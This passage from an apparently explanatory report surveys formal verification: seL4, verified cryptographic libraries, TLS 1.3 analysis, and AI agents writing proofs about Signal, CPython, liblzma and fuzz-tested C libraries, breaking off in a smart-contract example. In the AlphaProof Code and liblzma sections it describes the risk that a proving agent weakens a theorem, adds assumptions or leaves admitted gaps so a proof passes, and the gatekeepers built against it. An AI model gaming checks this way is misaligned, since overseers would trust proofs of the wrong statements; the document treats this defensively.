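Newer operating systems built on seL4 supply some of the missing parts. UNSW's LionsOS divides its services into small modules, most with fewer than 500 lines of code, and seL4 isolates each one. A second-year student wrote one of its Ethernet drivers in 569 lines, whereas the Linux driver for the same device has 4,775. LionsOS can also run an unmodified Linux driver in a virtual machine, but this is slower, and Heiser advises against it for safety-critical devices.

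Virtual machines also let owners move to seL4 gradually. A satellite project that builds on software from MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the US Air Force plans to run all the old flight software in one virtual machine at first. Developers would then move the applications out one at a time, keeping the system working at every stage. Until an application moves, it keeps any vulnerabilities it had, and an attacker who exploits one can reach everything else in that virtual machine.

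UNSW expects to finish verifying LionsOS in 2027. Even then, a system's security will depend on the programs that handle its secrets. In the quadcopter, a mistake in the cryptography could have let a forged command reach the flight computer even if isolation held.

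## Verified cryptography and network protocols in use

Cryptography was one of the first areas in which verified code reached ordinary users. A cipher or hash function often takes only a few hundred lines of code, a published standard defines its output exactly, and a single mistake can expose a private key.

Testing is also bad at finding some of these mistakes. Cryptographic code calculates with numbers of 256 bits or more, so it splits them into machine words and carries between the words, as in long addition. If a programmer forgets a carry that matters only when one 64-bit word has a particular value, a random test has a 2<sup>−64</sup> chance of hitting that value. A computer running a billion tests a second would need almost 600 years on average to hit it. An attacker who reads the code may be able to work out an input that triggers the mistake.

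### Proofs about designs, source code and binaries

A proof about a protocol may concern its design (which messages the parties exchange and how they respond), the source code that implements the design, or the compiled binary. Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL's source code. The heartbeat standard required receivers to discard the attacker's message, so a proof about the design would have succeeded even while servers running OpenSSL leaked their keys. Source code can also correctly implement a flawed design, and a compiler can introduce errors into correct source code.

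For designs, researchers use two kinds of proof. A symbolic proof assumes that the cryptography is perfect. It treats messages as expressions and lets the attacker intercept, replay and assemble them according to fixed rules, such as these for encryption:

```
from m and k             the attacker can make  enc(m, k)
from enc(m, k) and k     the attacker can get   m
```

In a symbolic model, no rule lets an attacker derive *m* from enc(*m*, *k*) without the key *k*. Tools such as ProVerif and Tamarin can analyse any number of simultaneous sessions. An analysis may prove that the attacker can never obtain the secret, produce an attack, or fail to reach a result. These tools are good at finding errors in a protocol's logic, but a symbolic proof does not cover weaknesses in the ciphers.

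A computational proof treats messages as strings of bits and the attacker as any algorithm with limited computing time. It shows how to turn a successful attack into a way of solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is hard. A simple theorem of this kind might be

$$\Pr[\text{attack succeeds}] \le q\,\varepsilon + \frac{q^2}{2^{257}}$$

Here *q* is the number of sessions and ε is the chance of solving the hard problem in about the same time. The last term allows for two sessions picking the same 256-bit random number. For a trillion sessions it is about 2<sup>−177</sup>, which is negligible. The theorem gives no useful guarantee if ε is large, as it would be for many current protocols if the attacker had a big enough quantum computer. Computational proofs assume less than symbolic ones, but they are longer and harder to automate.

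### How analysis changed TLS 1.3

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains the TLS standard, encouraged researchers to analyse drafts of TLS 1.3 before it published the final version in August 2018. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* cites an attack found this way, which let an adversary impersonate a client. Cas Cremers, Marko Horvat, Sam Scott and Thyla van der Merwe had modelled the tenth draft in Tamarin and proved its main security goals. They found the attack after adding a proposed feature that let a server ask for the client's certificate later in a connection.

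Suppose Alice connects to a malicious server, which at the same time connects to her bank as a client. TLS lets two parties resume an earlier session using a saved key and a label identifying that key. The malicious server gives Alice the same label it received from the bank. When Alice resumes her session, the malicious server resumes its own session with the bank and relays the random numbers in both directions. The two sessions have different keys, but their transcripts match. The bank then asks for a client certificate. The malicious server forwards the request to Alice, she signs her transcript, and the bank accepts her signature as proof that it is talking to her.

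The attack worked because nothing in the signed transcript depended on the session's key. In the final standard, the signature also covers messages computed from that key, so Alice's signature would not match the bank's session. The repair took very little work compared with Heartbleed's, because no server had to install a patch.

A team at Microsoft Research and the French institute Inria verified miTLS, an implementation of TLS. In 2015 the team also tested how other TLS libraries handled unexpected messages and discovered FREAK, an attack that made browsers accept 512-bit keys weak enough to break. But few people used miTLS. One reason, according to *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, is that its functions differ fundamentally from OpenSSL's, so developers would have had to rewrite their applications to switch.

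### HACL*

Parts of HACL*, a verified cryptographic library, spread much further because they could replace individual functions. HACL*'s developers write it in a subset of F*, a language in which code, specification and proof are written together. *PARseL* (2023) explains that the specifications come from the published standards and that a tool called KaRaMeL removes the proofs and produces readable C. A browser developer can compile that C as usual without knowing F*.

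*Verified Low-Level Programming Embedded in F\** (2017) describes the first version, which implemented the ciphers ChaCha20 and Salsa20, the message authenticator Poly1305 and the key exchange Curve25519. The developers proved that the code was memory-safe, functionally correct and resistant to certain side channels.

To see what such resistance involves, consider a program that checks a 16-byte authentication tag and stops at the first wrong byte. An attacker who can measure the time precisely learns how many leading bytes are right, and can guess the tag one byte at a time in at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 attempts, instead of up to 2<sup>128</sup>. A safer version always examines every byte:

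```c
uint8_t difference = 0;
for (size_t i = 0; i < 16; i++)
    difference |= tag[i] ^ expected[i];
```

HACL* enforces constant-time code by giving secret values a type that the program cannot branch on or use as an array index, and the F* checker rejects code that breaks this rule. The protection may not survive compilation, because an ordinary C compiler can turn branch-free code into code with a branch. CompCert, a verified C compiler, guarantees that the binary computes the right results, but it optimises less. *The Last Mile* (2019) notes that HACL*'s C can match the fastest unverified C only when compiled with an unverified compiler. Most users have chosen the faster code and therefore have to trust an unverified compiler.

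Even small components took some effort to adopt. Firefox's developers, the first major users, found the style of the generated C an obstacle. A commercial library also needs many near-identical versions of each algorithm for different processors. *Modularity, Code Specialization, and Zero-Cost Abstractions for Program Verification* (2021) describes how HACL*'s developers wrote and proved one general version and generated the specialised ones from it. The related library EverCrypt adds verified assembly code and picks the best version for the processor it is running on.

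### Deriving fast arithmetic with Fiat-Crypto

Fiat-Crypto, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, generates the arithmetic that elliptic-curve cryptography needs. Curve25519, for example, calculates modulo the prime *p* = 2<sup>255</sup> − 19. On a 64-bit processor, fast code splits each number into five digits of about 51 bits:

$$a = a_0 + 2^{51}a_1 + 2^{102}a_2 + 2^{153}a_3 + 2^{204}a_4$$

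Multiplying *a* by *b* gives terms of the form *a<sub>i</sub>b<sub>j</sub>*2<sup>51(*i*+*j*)</sup>. Whenever *i* + *j* is 5 or more, the term contains a factor of 2<sup>255</sup>, which equals 19 modulo *p*. The code can therefore multiply by 19 and add the term to a lower digit, which avoids a slow division. The lowest digit of the product becomes

$$r_0 = a_0b_0 + 19(a_1b_4 + a_2b_3 + a_3b_2 + a_4b_1)$$

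If every digit is below 2<sup>52</sup>, then *r*<sub>0</sub> is below 77 × 2<sup>104</sup>, which fits in 128 bits. Finally, the code carries the excess from each digit to the next.

Experts used to work this out by hand for each prime and type of processor. Fiat-Crypto starts from a multiplication routine for any number of digits, which its developers proved once, in Rocq, to multiply correctly modulo *p*. A user supplies the prime, the number of digits and the processor's word size. Fiat-Crypto then carries out every step that does not depend on *a* or *b*, such as unrolling loops and computing powers of two. This leaves straight-line code like the formula for *r*<sub>0</sub>. Next it calculates the largest value each variable can take, chooses a size for the variable and proves that nothing overflows.

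A new prime needs no new proof, and the developers generated competitive code for 80 primes. Users of the C output still have to trust the compiler and the step that prints the C code.

### Amazon, Apple and post-quantum libraries

Amazon has verified several parts of its own cryptography. By 2018 Amazon and Galois had proved that the message-authentication code in s2n, Amazon's TLS library, was correct, and had set the proof to rerun whenever a developer changed the code. Another Amazon library, s2n-bignum, consists of hand-optimised assembly routines for large numbers, and its proofs apply to the machine code. Verification also helped make the code faster, because engineers could optimise aggressively without worrying about breaking it. On Amazon's Graviton2 processor, the new routines produced 33% to 94% more RSA signatures per second, depending on the key size.

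Companies are now replacing algorithms that a quantum computer could break, and some verified the replacements from the start. Apple published its implementations of ML-KEM, which two parties use to agree on a key, and ML-DSA, which signs messages, with proofs that both follow the US federal standards. The table lists some of the wider deployments of verified code.

| Verified code | Function | Used in | Since |
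|---|---|---|---|
| HACL* | Curve25519 key exchange | Firefox 57 | November 2017 |
| Fiat-Crypto | elliptic-curve arithmetic | BoringSSL, the library in Google Chrome | 2018 |
| HACL* and Fiat-Crypto | key exchange for the WireGuard VPN | Linux 5.6 | March 2020 |
| HACL* | built-in hash functions | Python 3.12 | October 2023 |
| libcrux | ML-KEM | OpenSSH 9.9 | September 2024 |

Hundreds of millions of people run verified code when they use these programs. However, most of the proofs cover only individual algorithms, so a program can still use a correct algorithm insecurely, for example by accepting a key it should have rejected. Researchers have since reported defects in some verified libraries.

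### AlphaProof Code and the Signal protocol

In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced proofs connecting the security of the whole Signal protocol to the binary of libsignal, the widely used Rust library behind the Signal messaging app (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*). WhatsApp and Google Messages use versions of the same protocol.

Two people who start a Signal conversation first agree on a shared secret through a handshake called PQXDH, which combines elliptic curves with a post-quantum method. After that, a mechanism called the Triple Ratchet keeps changing the keys. In simplified form, each message key *m<sub>i</sub>* comes from a chain key *k<sub>i</sub>*:

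$$m_i = F(k_i), \qquad k_{i+1} = G(k_i)$$

*F* and *G* are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, and the phone deletes each key after use. Someone who steals *k*<sub>10</sub> cannot compute *k*<sub>9</sub> from it, so earlier messages stay secret, a property called forward secrecy. The thief can still compute *k*<sub>11</sub>, so the two phones regularly mix in new secrets, both elliptic-curve and post-quantum, that were not on the phone when the key was stolen. This makes the conversation private again, which is called post-compromise security.

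In the system described in *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), an agent under human guidance first writes the specifications in Lean. Antipov (2026) reports in *Шифрование Signal прошло математическую проверку Google. Но вопросы к безопасности остались* that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 helped with this step. Human experts reviewed every specification.

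The proofs also need a formal semantics of AArch64, the instruction set of 64-bit Arm processors, that defines exactly what each instruction does. For example, `add x0, x1, x2` sets register `x0` to the sum of `x1` and `x2` modulo 2<sup>64</sup>, moves on to the next instruction and changes nothing else. These definitions make it possible to prove what the binary does.

A team of Gemini agents then searches for proofs without human help. A gatekeeper accepts a proof only if Lean's checker confirms that it proves the approved specification. Otherwise, an agent that couldn't prove a theorem could weaken it or add an assumption that made it easier to prove, and Lean would accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

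The binary has about 140,000 instructions, and the agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, or 46 lines per instruction. Lean checks each step, so nobody has to read the whole proof, which a commenter on Schneier (2026), *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*, had asked about. People still have to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and AArch64 semantics, 0.4% of the length of the proof. The agents also flagged about 1% of the code for closer human review.

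*DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* reports that the team proved ten theorems. The theorems establish that messages are confidential and authentic, that the handshake's secret stays secret, and that the protocol has forward secrecy and post-compromise security under stated conditions. Some of the proofs are symbolic and others computational.

The team found no new vulnerabilities in libsignal. To check that the specifications could detect real flaws, the team put two old Signal bugs back into test copies. One bug saved an insecure session state, and the other broke the check of a public key when two parties reconnected. In both cases the agents proved that the program violated a security theorem. Such a proof is more convincing than a failed attempt to verify the program, which could simply mean that the agents were not good enough. But the team chose the bugs, and two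 cases cannot show that the specifications rule out every attack that matters. The agents also found 15 gaps and errors in an earlier academic analysis of the Double Ratchet, the Triple Ratchet's predecessor.

Antipov reports that five people did the work in four weeks, which is less than half a person-year. The seL4 proof took 20 person-years, including the work on its tools. This comparison overstates AlphaProof Code's advantage, because the four weeks exclude the time spent building the system, and the team could draw on earlier proofs about Signal. Galois had verified small parts of an older C version, as its *Of Protocols and Pythons* describes, and the company Cryspen had worked on Signal's post-quantum protocol in 2025. Google has not disclosed the computing cost, but told *Wired* that the method was computationally demanding.

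### What the Signal proofs leave out

The binary that DeepMind verified is a small command-line program linked to libsignal version 0.105.4 and compiled for Linux on AArch64, not the Signal app. The theorems cover the parts of the library that this program uses to start one-to-one conversations and exchange messages. They do not cover group chats, accounts with several devices or the rest of the app. The team did not modify the library's source code, so the same security properties probably hold on phones, but Signal's Android and iPhone apps contain different binaries.

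The proofs also exclude key generation, as EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) points out. This omission is serious because predictable keys defeat any protocol. In 2008, Debian Linux developers discovered that a change to their version of OpenSSL had left only 32,768 possible keys for each type and size of key on a given kind of processor, few enough for an attacker to try them all. The proofs don't cover side channels either, and they assume that the underlying algorithms, such as the ciphers, are secure.

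The proofs only partly cover attacks by quantum computers. The computational proofs are limited to attackers with ordinary computers, but a separate symbolic proof covers someone who records a handshake today and attacks it with a quantum computer later.

An attacker may also be able to bypass the encryption. Before a conversation starts, the Signal app asks a server for the other person's public key. Trail of Bits (2026) explains that a compromised server could supply the attacker's key instead. The app would then encrypt every message correctly, but the attacker could read it. Users can detect this by comparing safety numbers, and Signal now offers an automatic check with outside auditors, but the AlphaProof Code theorems do not cover that check. They also do not apply to other apps' implementations of the protocol. Antipov mentions a 2026 study that found differences between libsignal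 and the code in WhatsApp Web.

### Signal Shot

Signal Shot, a public project with a similar goal, was already under way. Signal, the Beneficial AI Foundation and the Lean FRO, which develops Lean, announced it on 21 April 2026. According to de Moura (2026) in *Lean*, it aims to verify both the Signal protocol and its Rust implementation. Bhargavan (2026), in *Software Verification in Lean*, presents it as a challenge to the whole verification community.

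Signal Shot works on the source code in stages. According to slides by the Beneficial AI Foundation (2026), some participants first prove the security of the protocol's design while others verify individual Rust functions. The next stage connects the two, and the last stages cover managing sessions and combining the parts of the protocol.

To bring the functions into Lean, the project uses Aeneas, a tool that takes advantage of Rust's ownership rules. Consider a function that adds 1 to a number through a writable reference:

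```rust
fn increment(x: &mut u32) { *x += 1; }
```

While this reference exists, safe Rust allows no other access to the number. Aeneas can therefore translate the function into a mathematical one that takes the old value and returns the new one, or an error if the sum does not fit in 32 bits. Whoever writes the proof never has to consider whether some other pointer might change the number, which is one of the main difficulties in verifying C.

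DeepMind announced its proofs less than seven months after Signal Shot began, but a source-code proof would still be useful. It could apply to the Android, iPhone and desktop versions at once, provided that Aeneas and the compilers are correct. A proof about a binary doesn't require trusting either, and *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports one for a complete Linux program on x86. But a newer compiler can produce different instructions even from unchanged source code, and someone then has to adapt the proof. For an app with frequent releases, binary proofs will be practical only if AI agents can update them cheaply.

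## AI-written proofs about existing programs

Cryptographic code usually implements a standard that defines the correct output. Most other software has no such standard, and its developers never planned to prove anything about it. In 2026, AI agents nevertheless began to write proofs about ordinary C libraries, mostly of weaker properties such as never crashing.

### How an agent builds a proof

In a system like Rocq or Lean, a proof starts with a goal, the statement to prove. The user enters a step, such as splitting the goal into two cases. The system either rejects the step or replaces the goal with simpler ones, and the proof is finished when no goals remain. An AI agent works in the same loop, reading the goal, proposing a step and trying something else if the step fails.

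Here is a line from CPython, the C program that runs almost all Python code. It calculates how many numbers are in a range that starts at `lo`, stops before `hi` and goes up by `step`:

```c
return 1UL + (hi - 1UL - lo) / step;
```

The inputs are signed 64-bit integers, from −2<sup>63</sup> to 2<sup>63</sup> − 1. Writing `1UL` instead of `1` makes C calculate with unsigned integers, which go from 0 to 2<sup>64</sup> − 1. To prove the line correct, an agent has to show that the expression in brackets fits in that range. It can't be negative, because this line runs only if `lo` is less than `hi`, and its largest possible value is

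$$(2^{63}-1) - 1 - (-2^{63}) = 2^{64}-2$$

That fits, and so does the result after adding 1. If the programmer had written a plain `1`, C would use signed arithmetic, and the agent would have to prove that `hi - 1 - lo` is at most 2<sup>63</sup> − 1. This is false when, for example, `hi` is 2<sup>63</sup> − 1 and `lo` is −2, so no proof exists. The agent would get stuck on this goal, which would show the programmer where the bug is.

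In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 copy CPython's functions into Lean line by line, test each copy against the real Python on tens of thousands of inputs, and prove theorems about it. This led to 418 bug reports. Most of the bugs are small, but about 55 of them let ordinary Python code crash the interpreter or corrupt memory. The proofs are about the copies, however, and testing is the only evidence that a copy matches the original C code. After 613,318 lines of Lean, the accepted copies cover 16% of CPython, not counting code that the project left out, such as memory bookkeeping.

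Proof attempts can also expose bugs that AI systems miss when they only read the code. Engineers working on the Monad blockchain describe several such bugs in *finding bugs that frontier models miss*.

A proof can also fail because the agent is not good enough at writing proofs, or because the specification lacks an assumption that every caller satisfies. Someone has to work out the cause before changing the code or the specification.

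### Why an unreliable prover is good enough

Language models make mistakes, but the checker discards the mistakes cheaply. Suppose an agent finds a valid proof of some lemma in only 5% of its attempts. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 60 would be

$$1 - 0.95^{60} \approx 95\%$$

and nobody would have to read the failures. An agent that reports suspected vulnerabilities also makes false claims, but there a person or a further test has to sort them from the true ones. Once the statement is right, Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, points out, all that matters in principle is that a proof exists. It can be ugly, repetitive or far longer than necessary.

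The agent must not be able to change the statement it is proving, though, or leave a gap in the proof. Rocq allows such gaps, since users can mark a lemma as admitted and go on as if they had proved it. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues, 2026) describes safeguards against both. The agents could not edit specifications, and Rocq listed every assumption behind each finished proof. An agent that judged a goal unprovable had to explain why and propose an exact change to the specification, which took effect only if a person approved it. AlphaProof Code's gatekeeper does a similar job for the Signal proofs.

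Agents also need less supervision than they used to. When Claude Code was new, Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* found that it was surprisingly good at individual proof steps but still needed a human "project manager". In the liblzma project, another agent did much of the managing. It gave goals to the proving agents, rechecked their work and passed unfinished proofs from one session to the next.

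### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

The largest project so far took its specifications from fuzz tests. Google's OSS-Fuzz service continuously fuzzes open-source libraries through entry points, short functions that pass generated bytes to the library. A typical one looks like this:

```c
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    document *d = parse(data, size);
    if (d) release(d);
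    return 0;
}
```

Anthropic and the verification company Theorem turned such functions into theorems of roughly this form:

```
for every input smaller than 64 MB,
the compiled program exits normally, with no crash,
memory-safety error or failed assertion
```

Some fuzz tests check for more than crashes, which makes the theorem stronger. A test might compress its input, decompress the result and assert that it matches the original. Proving that this assertion never fails proves that decompression always reverses compression, at least with the settings the test uses.

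Claude proved theorems for 239 entry points in 123 libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs are about RISC-V binaries and total about 180 million lines of Rocq (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). That is an average of about 750,000 lines per entry point, while all the proofs about seL4 together come to well over a million lines. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives about 600,000 lines for a binary with 18,000 instructions, or 33 lines per instruction, compared with 46 in AlphaProof Code's proofs of much stronger properties.

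The attempts uncovered hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and Claude wrote fixes for them. One bug was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used XML parser, and is now listed as CVE-2026-56132. Others were logic errors. If a library needed a fix, the theorem applies to the fixed version. Users of the old version remain exposed until they update, as they did after Heartbleed.

Anthropic is publishing the proofs for libraries that needed no changes, along with the specifications that Claude could not prove. The unproved specifications show where the method currently fails, and other provers can attempt them.

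### What the fuzz-test theorems assume

Each theorem covers only the code its entry point can reach. A fuzz test for OpenSSL that only parses certificates would never run the heartbeat code, so a proof based on that test could succeed with Heartbleed still in the library. A proof about `parse` with its default settings does not cover a program that turns on an unusual option or passes the wrong length. The quality of the guarantee therefore depends on tests that developers wrote for a different purpose, which gives them another reason to write good fuzz tests.

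The theorems also assume a simplified computer. Each program has a single thread, so data races cannot occur. It is statically linked, meaning the binary contains all the library code it uses. It runs with a fixed amount of memory on a model of Linux. Real programs often have many threads and load shared libraries when they start.

Most computers that run these libraries have x86 or Arm processors, and a proof about RISC-V code may not carry over even if the C source is identical. Consider a program that uses a byte of input as an index into a table of 256 entries:

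```c
char c = input[i];
result = table[c];
```

In C, whether `char` is signed depends on the platform. On RISC-V Linux it is unsigned, so a byte with the value 200 gives the index 200, which is in bounds. On x86 Linux it is normally signed, and the same byte gives 200 − 256 = −56, which is before the start of the table. The x86 binary therefore has a vulnerability even though the RISC-V binary is safe for every input. Libraries may also include fast assembly code for x86 that a RISC-V build leaves out.

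These differences probably affect a small minority of memory errors, since a check that is missing on one processor is usually missing on all of them. The RISC-V proofs are therefore good evidence about the x86 versions, though not proof.

### Proving the C source of liblzma

One way to avoid choosing a processor is to prove something about the source code, as Shlyakhtun and colleagues did for part of liblzma, the library that decompresses `.xz` files on most Linux systems. In 2024 an attacker planted a backdoor in liblzma through its release and build process, so a proof about the decoder's C code would not have stopped it.

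The LZMA format compresses repeated data by replacing it with instructions to go back *d* bytes in the output and copy *n* bytes from there. The decoder keeps its recent output in a circular buffer, which wraps around from its last position to its first. A malicious file can contain an instruction to go back further than the decoder has written, so the proof must show that the decoder rejects such instructions and that every index stays inside the buffer. The source and destination may also overlap. With *d* = 1 and *n* = 100, the decoder repeats the last byte 100 times, each time reading the byte it has just written. A specification like the one for `copy`, which forbids overlap, would exclude files that the decoder has to handle.

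The project used the Verified Software Toolchain, a system for proving properties of C programs in Rocq. Each function has a contract with a precondition and a postcondition. The agents proved that 22 decoder functions are memory-safe and that, if they return, their results match a mathematical model of the decoder. The proofs took 1,595 agent sessions over 70 days. People wrote and reviewed the models and contracts.

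The longest proof, for the decoder's core function, has 183,268 lines. The function has 338 lines of C, so there are about 540 lines of proof for each line of code, compared with 24 in the original seL4 proof. The ratio is high partly because the function relies heavily on macros and grows to 1,934 lines when the compiler expands them.

Each theorem assumes that the other functions meet their contracts, and none shows that the decoder always finishes. The project also left out the code that parses the `.xz` container around the compressed data. Shlyakhtun and colleagues had to rewrite the main function before they could start, because the original jumps into the middle of a loop, which the toolchain does not support. They had rejected SQLite, Lua and Brotli as too large or too dependent on unsupported features of C.

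### Source code compared with binaries

The liblzma proof revealed one fault that a proof about a binary would normally miss. When the decoder receives no input, it can add zero to a null pointer and subtract one null pointer from another. On an ordinary processor this is harmless, because the machine code calculates 0 + 0 and 0 − 0. But the version of the C standard that the project follows leaves both operations undefined, so a compiler may assume they never happen and optimise the surrounding code accordingly. A proof about one binary covers whatever its compiler did, but it does not protect someone who builds the library with a different compiler.

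Whether a proof about source code also holds for the binary depends on the compiler. The liblzma project used CompCert's formal semantics of C, so compiling with CompCert could extend the guarantee to the binary, but Linux distributions normally use GCC or Clang.

Tools such as Aeneas make source-level proofs about Rust code easier. Runtime Verification's *Verifying Linux's Rust Code* presents a proof about the part of Android's Binder driver that decodes objects sent by ordinary programs. The proof shows that this code returns either a valid object or an error for any bytes it receives, and never panics. It depends on one unproved assumption about the sizes of data types. It covers only this decoder, so it would not have prevented the linked-list flaw in Binder.

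Binary proofs are at an earlier stage on x86, the most common processor type for servers and desktop computers. The proof by the security company Zellic and its partner V12, which Leip announced in October, follows a run of one Linux program from when the kernel loads it until it exits. Most of the difficulty came from glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems. Before reaching its own `main` function, a simple program executes about ten times as many different instructions on x86 with glibc as it does on RISC-V with musl, the smaller library that Anthropic and Theorem used.

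The musl function for comparing two strings on RISC-V has 14 instructions, four of which are branches. The glibc version that Zellic had to verify on x86 has 316 instructions, including 45 jumps. glibc picks a version to suit the processor, so the theorem assumes the exact processor model of Zellic's test machine. It also assumes that every request to the kernel for memory succeeds, and it allows the program to crash before `main` begins. Zellic took about six weeks to get this far with the help of AI models, and much of what it built should be reusable for other programs.

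Leip argues that binary proofs are worth the extra length because people have to take less on trust. A machine instruction has a simpler meaning than a C statement, and a single model covers programs from any compiler or language. The argument seems right for software that a supplier ships as one fixed build, but less so for a library like liblzma, which thousands of projects compile for themselves.

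### What the zlib theorem leaves out

AI agents have also ported zlib, a compression library found in almost every operating system, to Lean. The port is a new program, so its theorems do not apply to the C version that people already use. Its main theorem is short enough to give in full. Let *C*(*x*, *l*) be the result of compressing the data *x* at compression level *l*, and let *D* be the decompression function. Then

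$$D(C(x, l)) = x \quad \text{for every } x \text{ shorter than } 2^{30} \text{ bytes and every } l$$

This looks like a complete description of what a compression library should do, but it covers only the decompression of data that came from *C*. An attacker can send anything. Consider a useless pair of functions that also satisfies the theorem:

```
C(x, l)   put the byte 1 in front of x
D(y)      if y starts with the byte 1, return the rest of y
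          otherwise return a gigabyte of zeros
```

Decompression always reverses compression, yet a one-byte message containing a 2 makes the server fill a gigabyte of memory. This *C* also compresses nothing, and no other zlib program could read its output. The round-trip theorem alone does not rule out this behaviour, though the real port does not behave this way.

A server that accepts files from strangers needs a different theorem. It should establish that, for any input *y*, *D*(*y*) finishes within stated limits on time and memory and returns either data or an error. The limits matter even for valid input, because zlib's format can shrink repetitive data about a thousandfold, so a one-megabyte file can expand to a gigabyte. Proving compatibility requires a proof that the code follows the published standard. Anthropic and Theorem had Claude write such a proof for the zlib code in the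 Linux kernel, using the standard, RFC 1950, as the specification.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) discusses the results of fuzzing the Lean port with Claude's help. In 105 million runs, the port's own code had no memory errors, but Claude found two bugs in code that the proofs did not cover. One was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs. The other was a denial-of-service vulnerability in an unverified part of the port.

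Many programs have no published standard, so the specification itself needs testing, because a program can be proved to follow a specification that is wrong. For a subset of Python, Claude wrote an interpreter in Rust and a proof that it follows a formal description of how CPython behaves. Anthropic and Theorem then ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both that interpreter and CPython. OpenNET reports that the results agreed in 99.95% of cases, which leaves about 850 programs that behaved differently, all because of known edge cases.

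### Comparing the projects

AutoReal-Prover was built to test how well a small model can prove theorems from a real verification project. It has about 7 billion parameters, so an organisation can run it on its own machines without sending code to an AI company. It proved 341 of 660 theorems from the seL4 proofs (51.67%), whereas earlier attempts on seL4 had reached 27.06%.

The seL4 team had already written the specification, chosen the invariants and divided the proof into manageable lemmas, and much of the original effort went into those decisions. Proving half of the theorems therefore does not mean that the model could do half the work of verifying a kernel. The remaining half may also be much harder. The liblzma agents, by contrast, had to finish every goal in a function before it counted as verified.

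Keles (2026) complains in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people mean very different things when they call software "formally verified". The projects in this table have little in common except that AI wrote proofs and a checker accepted them.

| Project | Object of the proof | Property | Proof size | Human role | Trusted base, besides the specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Theorem | RISC-V binaries using 123 libraries | no listed failure from 239 entry points | about 180 million lines | developers had already written the fuzz tests | Rocq's checker; models of RISC-V and Linux |
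| liblzma | C source of 22 functions | memory safety; correct results if the function returns | 183,268 lines for the largest function | wrote models and contracts, approved changes | Rocq's checker; C semantics; the compiler |
| Zellic and V12 | one x86 Linux program | runs that reach `main` end as specified | – | experts guided the models | Lean's checker; models of x86 and Linux |
| zlib port | new program in Lean | decompression reverses compression | – | gave the agents limited guidance | Lean's checker, compiler and runtime |
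| AutoReal-Prover | theorems about seL4 | varies by theorem | 341 theorems proved | wrote every statement and the surrounding proofs | Isabelle's checker; seL4's models |

The "human role" column matters most for judging how far these methods will spread. Tolmach and Klaus describe how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, asked Opus 5.5 to formalise a software kit in Lean and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a few short prompts. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but they don't think it shows that the code is correct, because the model also chose what to prove. Reusing fuzz tests partly avoids this problem, since people wrote the tests before any prover was involved.

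The seL4 team put a lot of work into organising its proofs so that people could repair them after each code change. Langley expects this to matter less as automation improves, because an agent can simply write a new proof. Checking the proof still takes time and memory. Checking a single liblzma file could take hours and up to 20 GB of memory, although agents later made most of the files they worked on at least 30% faster to check. With fuzz-test theorems, a new release often needs a new proof but no new specification, because the library's developers keep the test working anyway.

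## Formal verification of smart contracts

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. Its owner often cannot publish a fixed version with a new proof, as the maintainers of a compression library can. On Ethereum and similar blockchains, contracts run exchanges, loans and savings pools, and hold tens of billions of dollars. Anyone can call a contract by sending it a transaction, which either finishes completely or changes nothing.

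Smart contracts are an early test of proving software correct before attackers reach it. Anyone can read the compiled code, and usually the source code too, and an attacker who finds a flaw can take the money directly. The programs are small. Eight that the security company Dedaub audited ranged from a few hundred lines to about 12,000. Owners often cannot repair a flawed contract. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected 541 real attacks in *CyberChainBench*, and only 153 involved a proxy, a contract that forwards calls to code its owner can replace.

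Memory safety would have done little against these attacks. Huang and colleagues attribute 32% to accounting errors, 23% to manipulated prices, 18% to missing access controls, 17% to unchecked inputs and 9% to reentrancy, in which a contract calls another contract that calls back before the first has updated its records. To rule out such flaws, a proof has to show that the contract does what it is supposed to do.

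### Proving that a pool can pay its depositors

Contracts run on the Ethereum virtual machine (EVM), which has a fairly simple instruction set and operates on 256-bit integers. The EVM processes one transaction at a time, so there are no data races, and each instruction costs a fee, so every run ends. These properties make a formal semantics much easier to write for the EVM than for C or x86.

KEVM, from Runtime Verification, is a formal semantics of the Ethereum Virtual Machine. Livnev and Lundfall's *Formally verified EVM golf and reverse bug bounties* presents tools based on KEVM that verified the core contracts of Dai, a cryptocurrency designed to stay worth one US dollar. Nethermind's *How We Formalized Ethereum Execution* (2026) describes another semantics, written in Lean and tested against Ethereum's official test suite.

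Many proofs about contracts establish an invariant, a statement that is true before and after every transaction. Dimitrov, Permenev and colleagues, in *Formal verification of smart contracts made easy*, use the example that deposits never add up to more than the contract's balance. Suppose a pool holds *H* tokens, has issued *S* shares and promises to pay 3 tokens per share. It can pay everyone if

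$$H \ge 3S$$

A user who withdraws *x* tokens gives up *b* shares, so the pool then holds *H* − *x* tokens and owes 3(*S* − *b*). If the invariant was true before, it is still true afterwards as long as 3*b* ≥ *x*. However, the EVM has only whole numbers, so *b* cannot always equal *x*/3. As the verification company Certora points out, every division forces the programmer to round up or down. Here is what happens when the pool has 300 tokens and 100 shares and a user withdraws 2 tokens:

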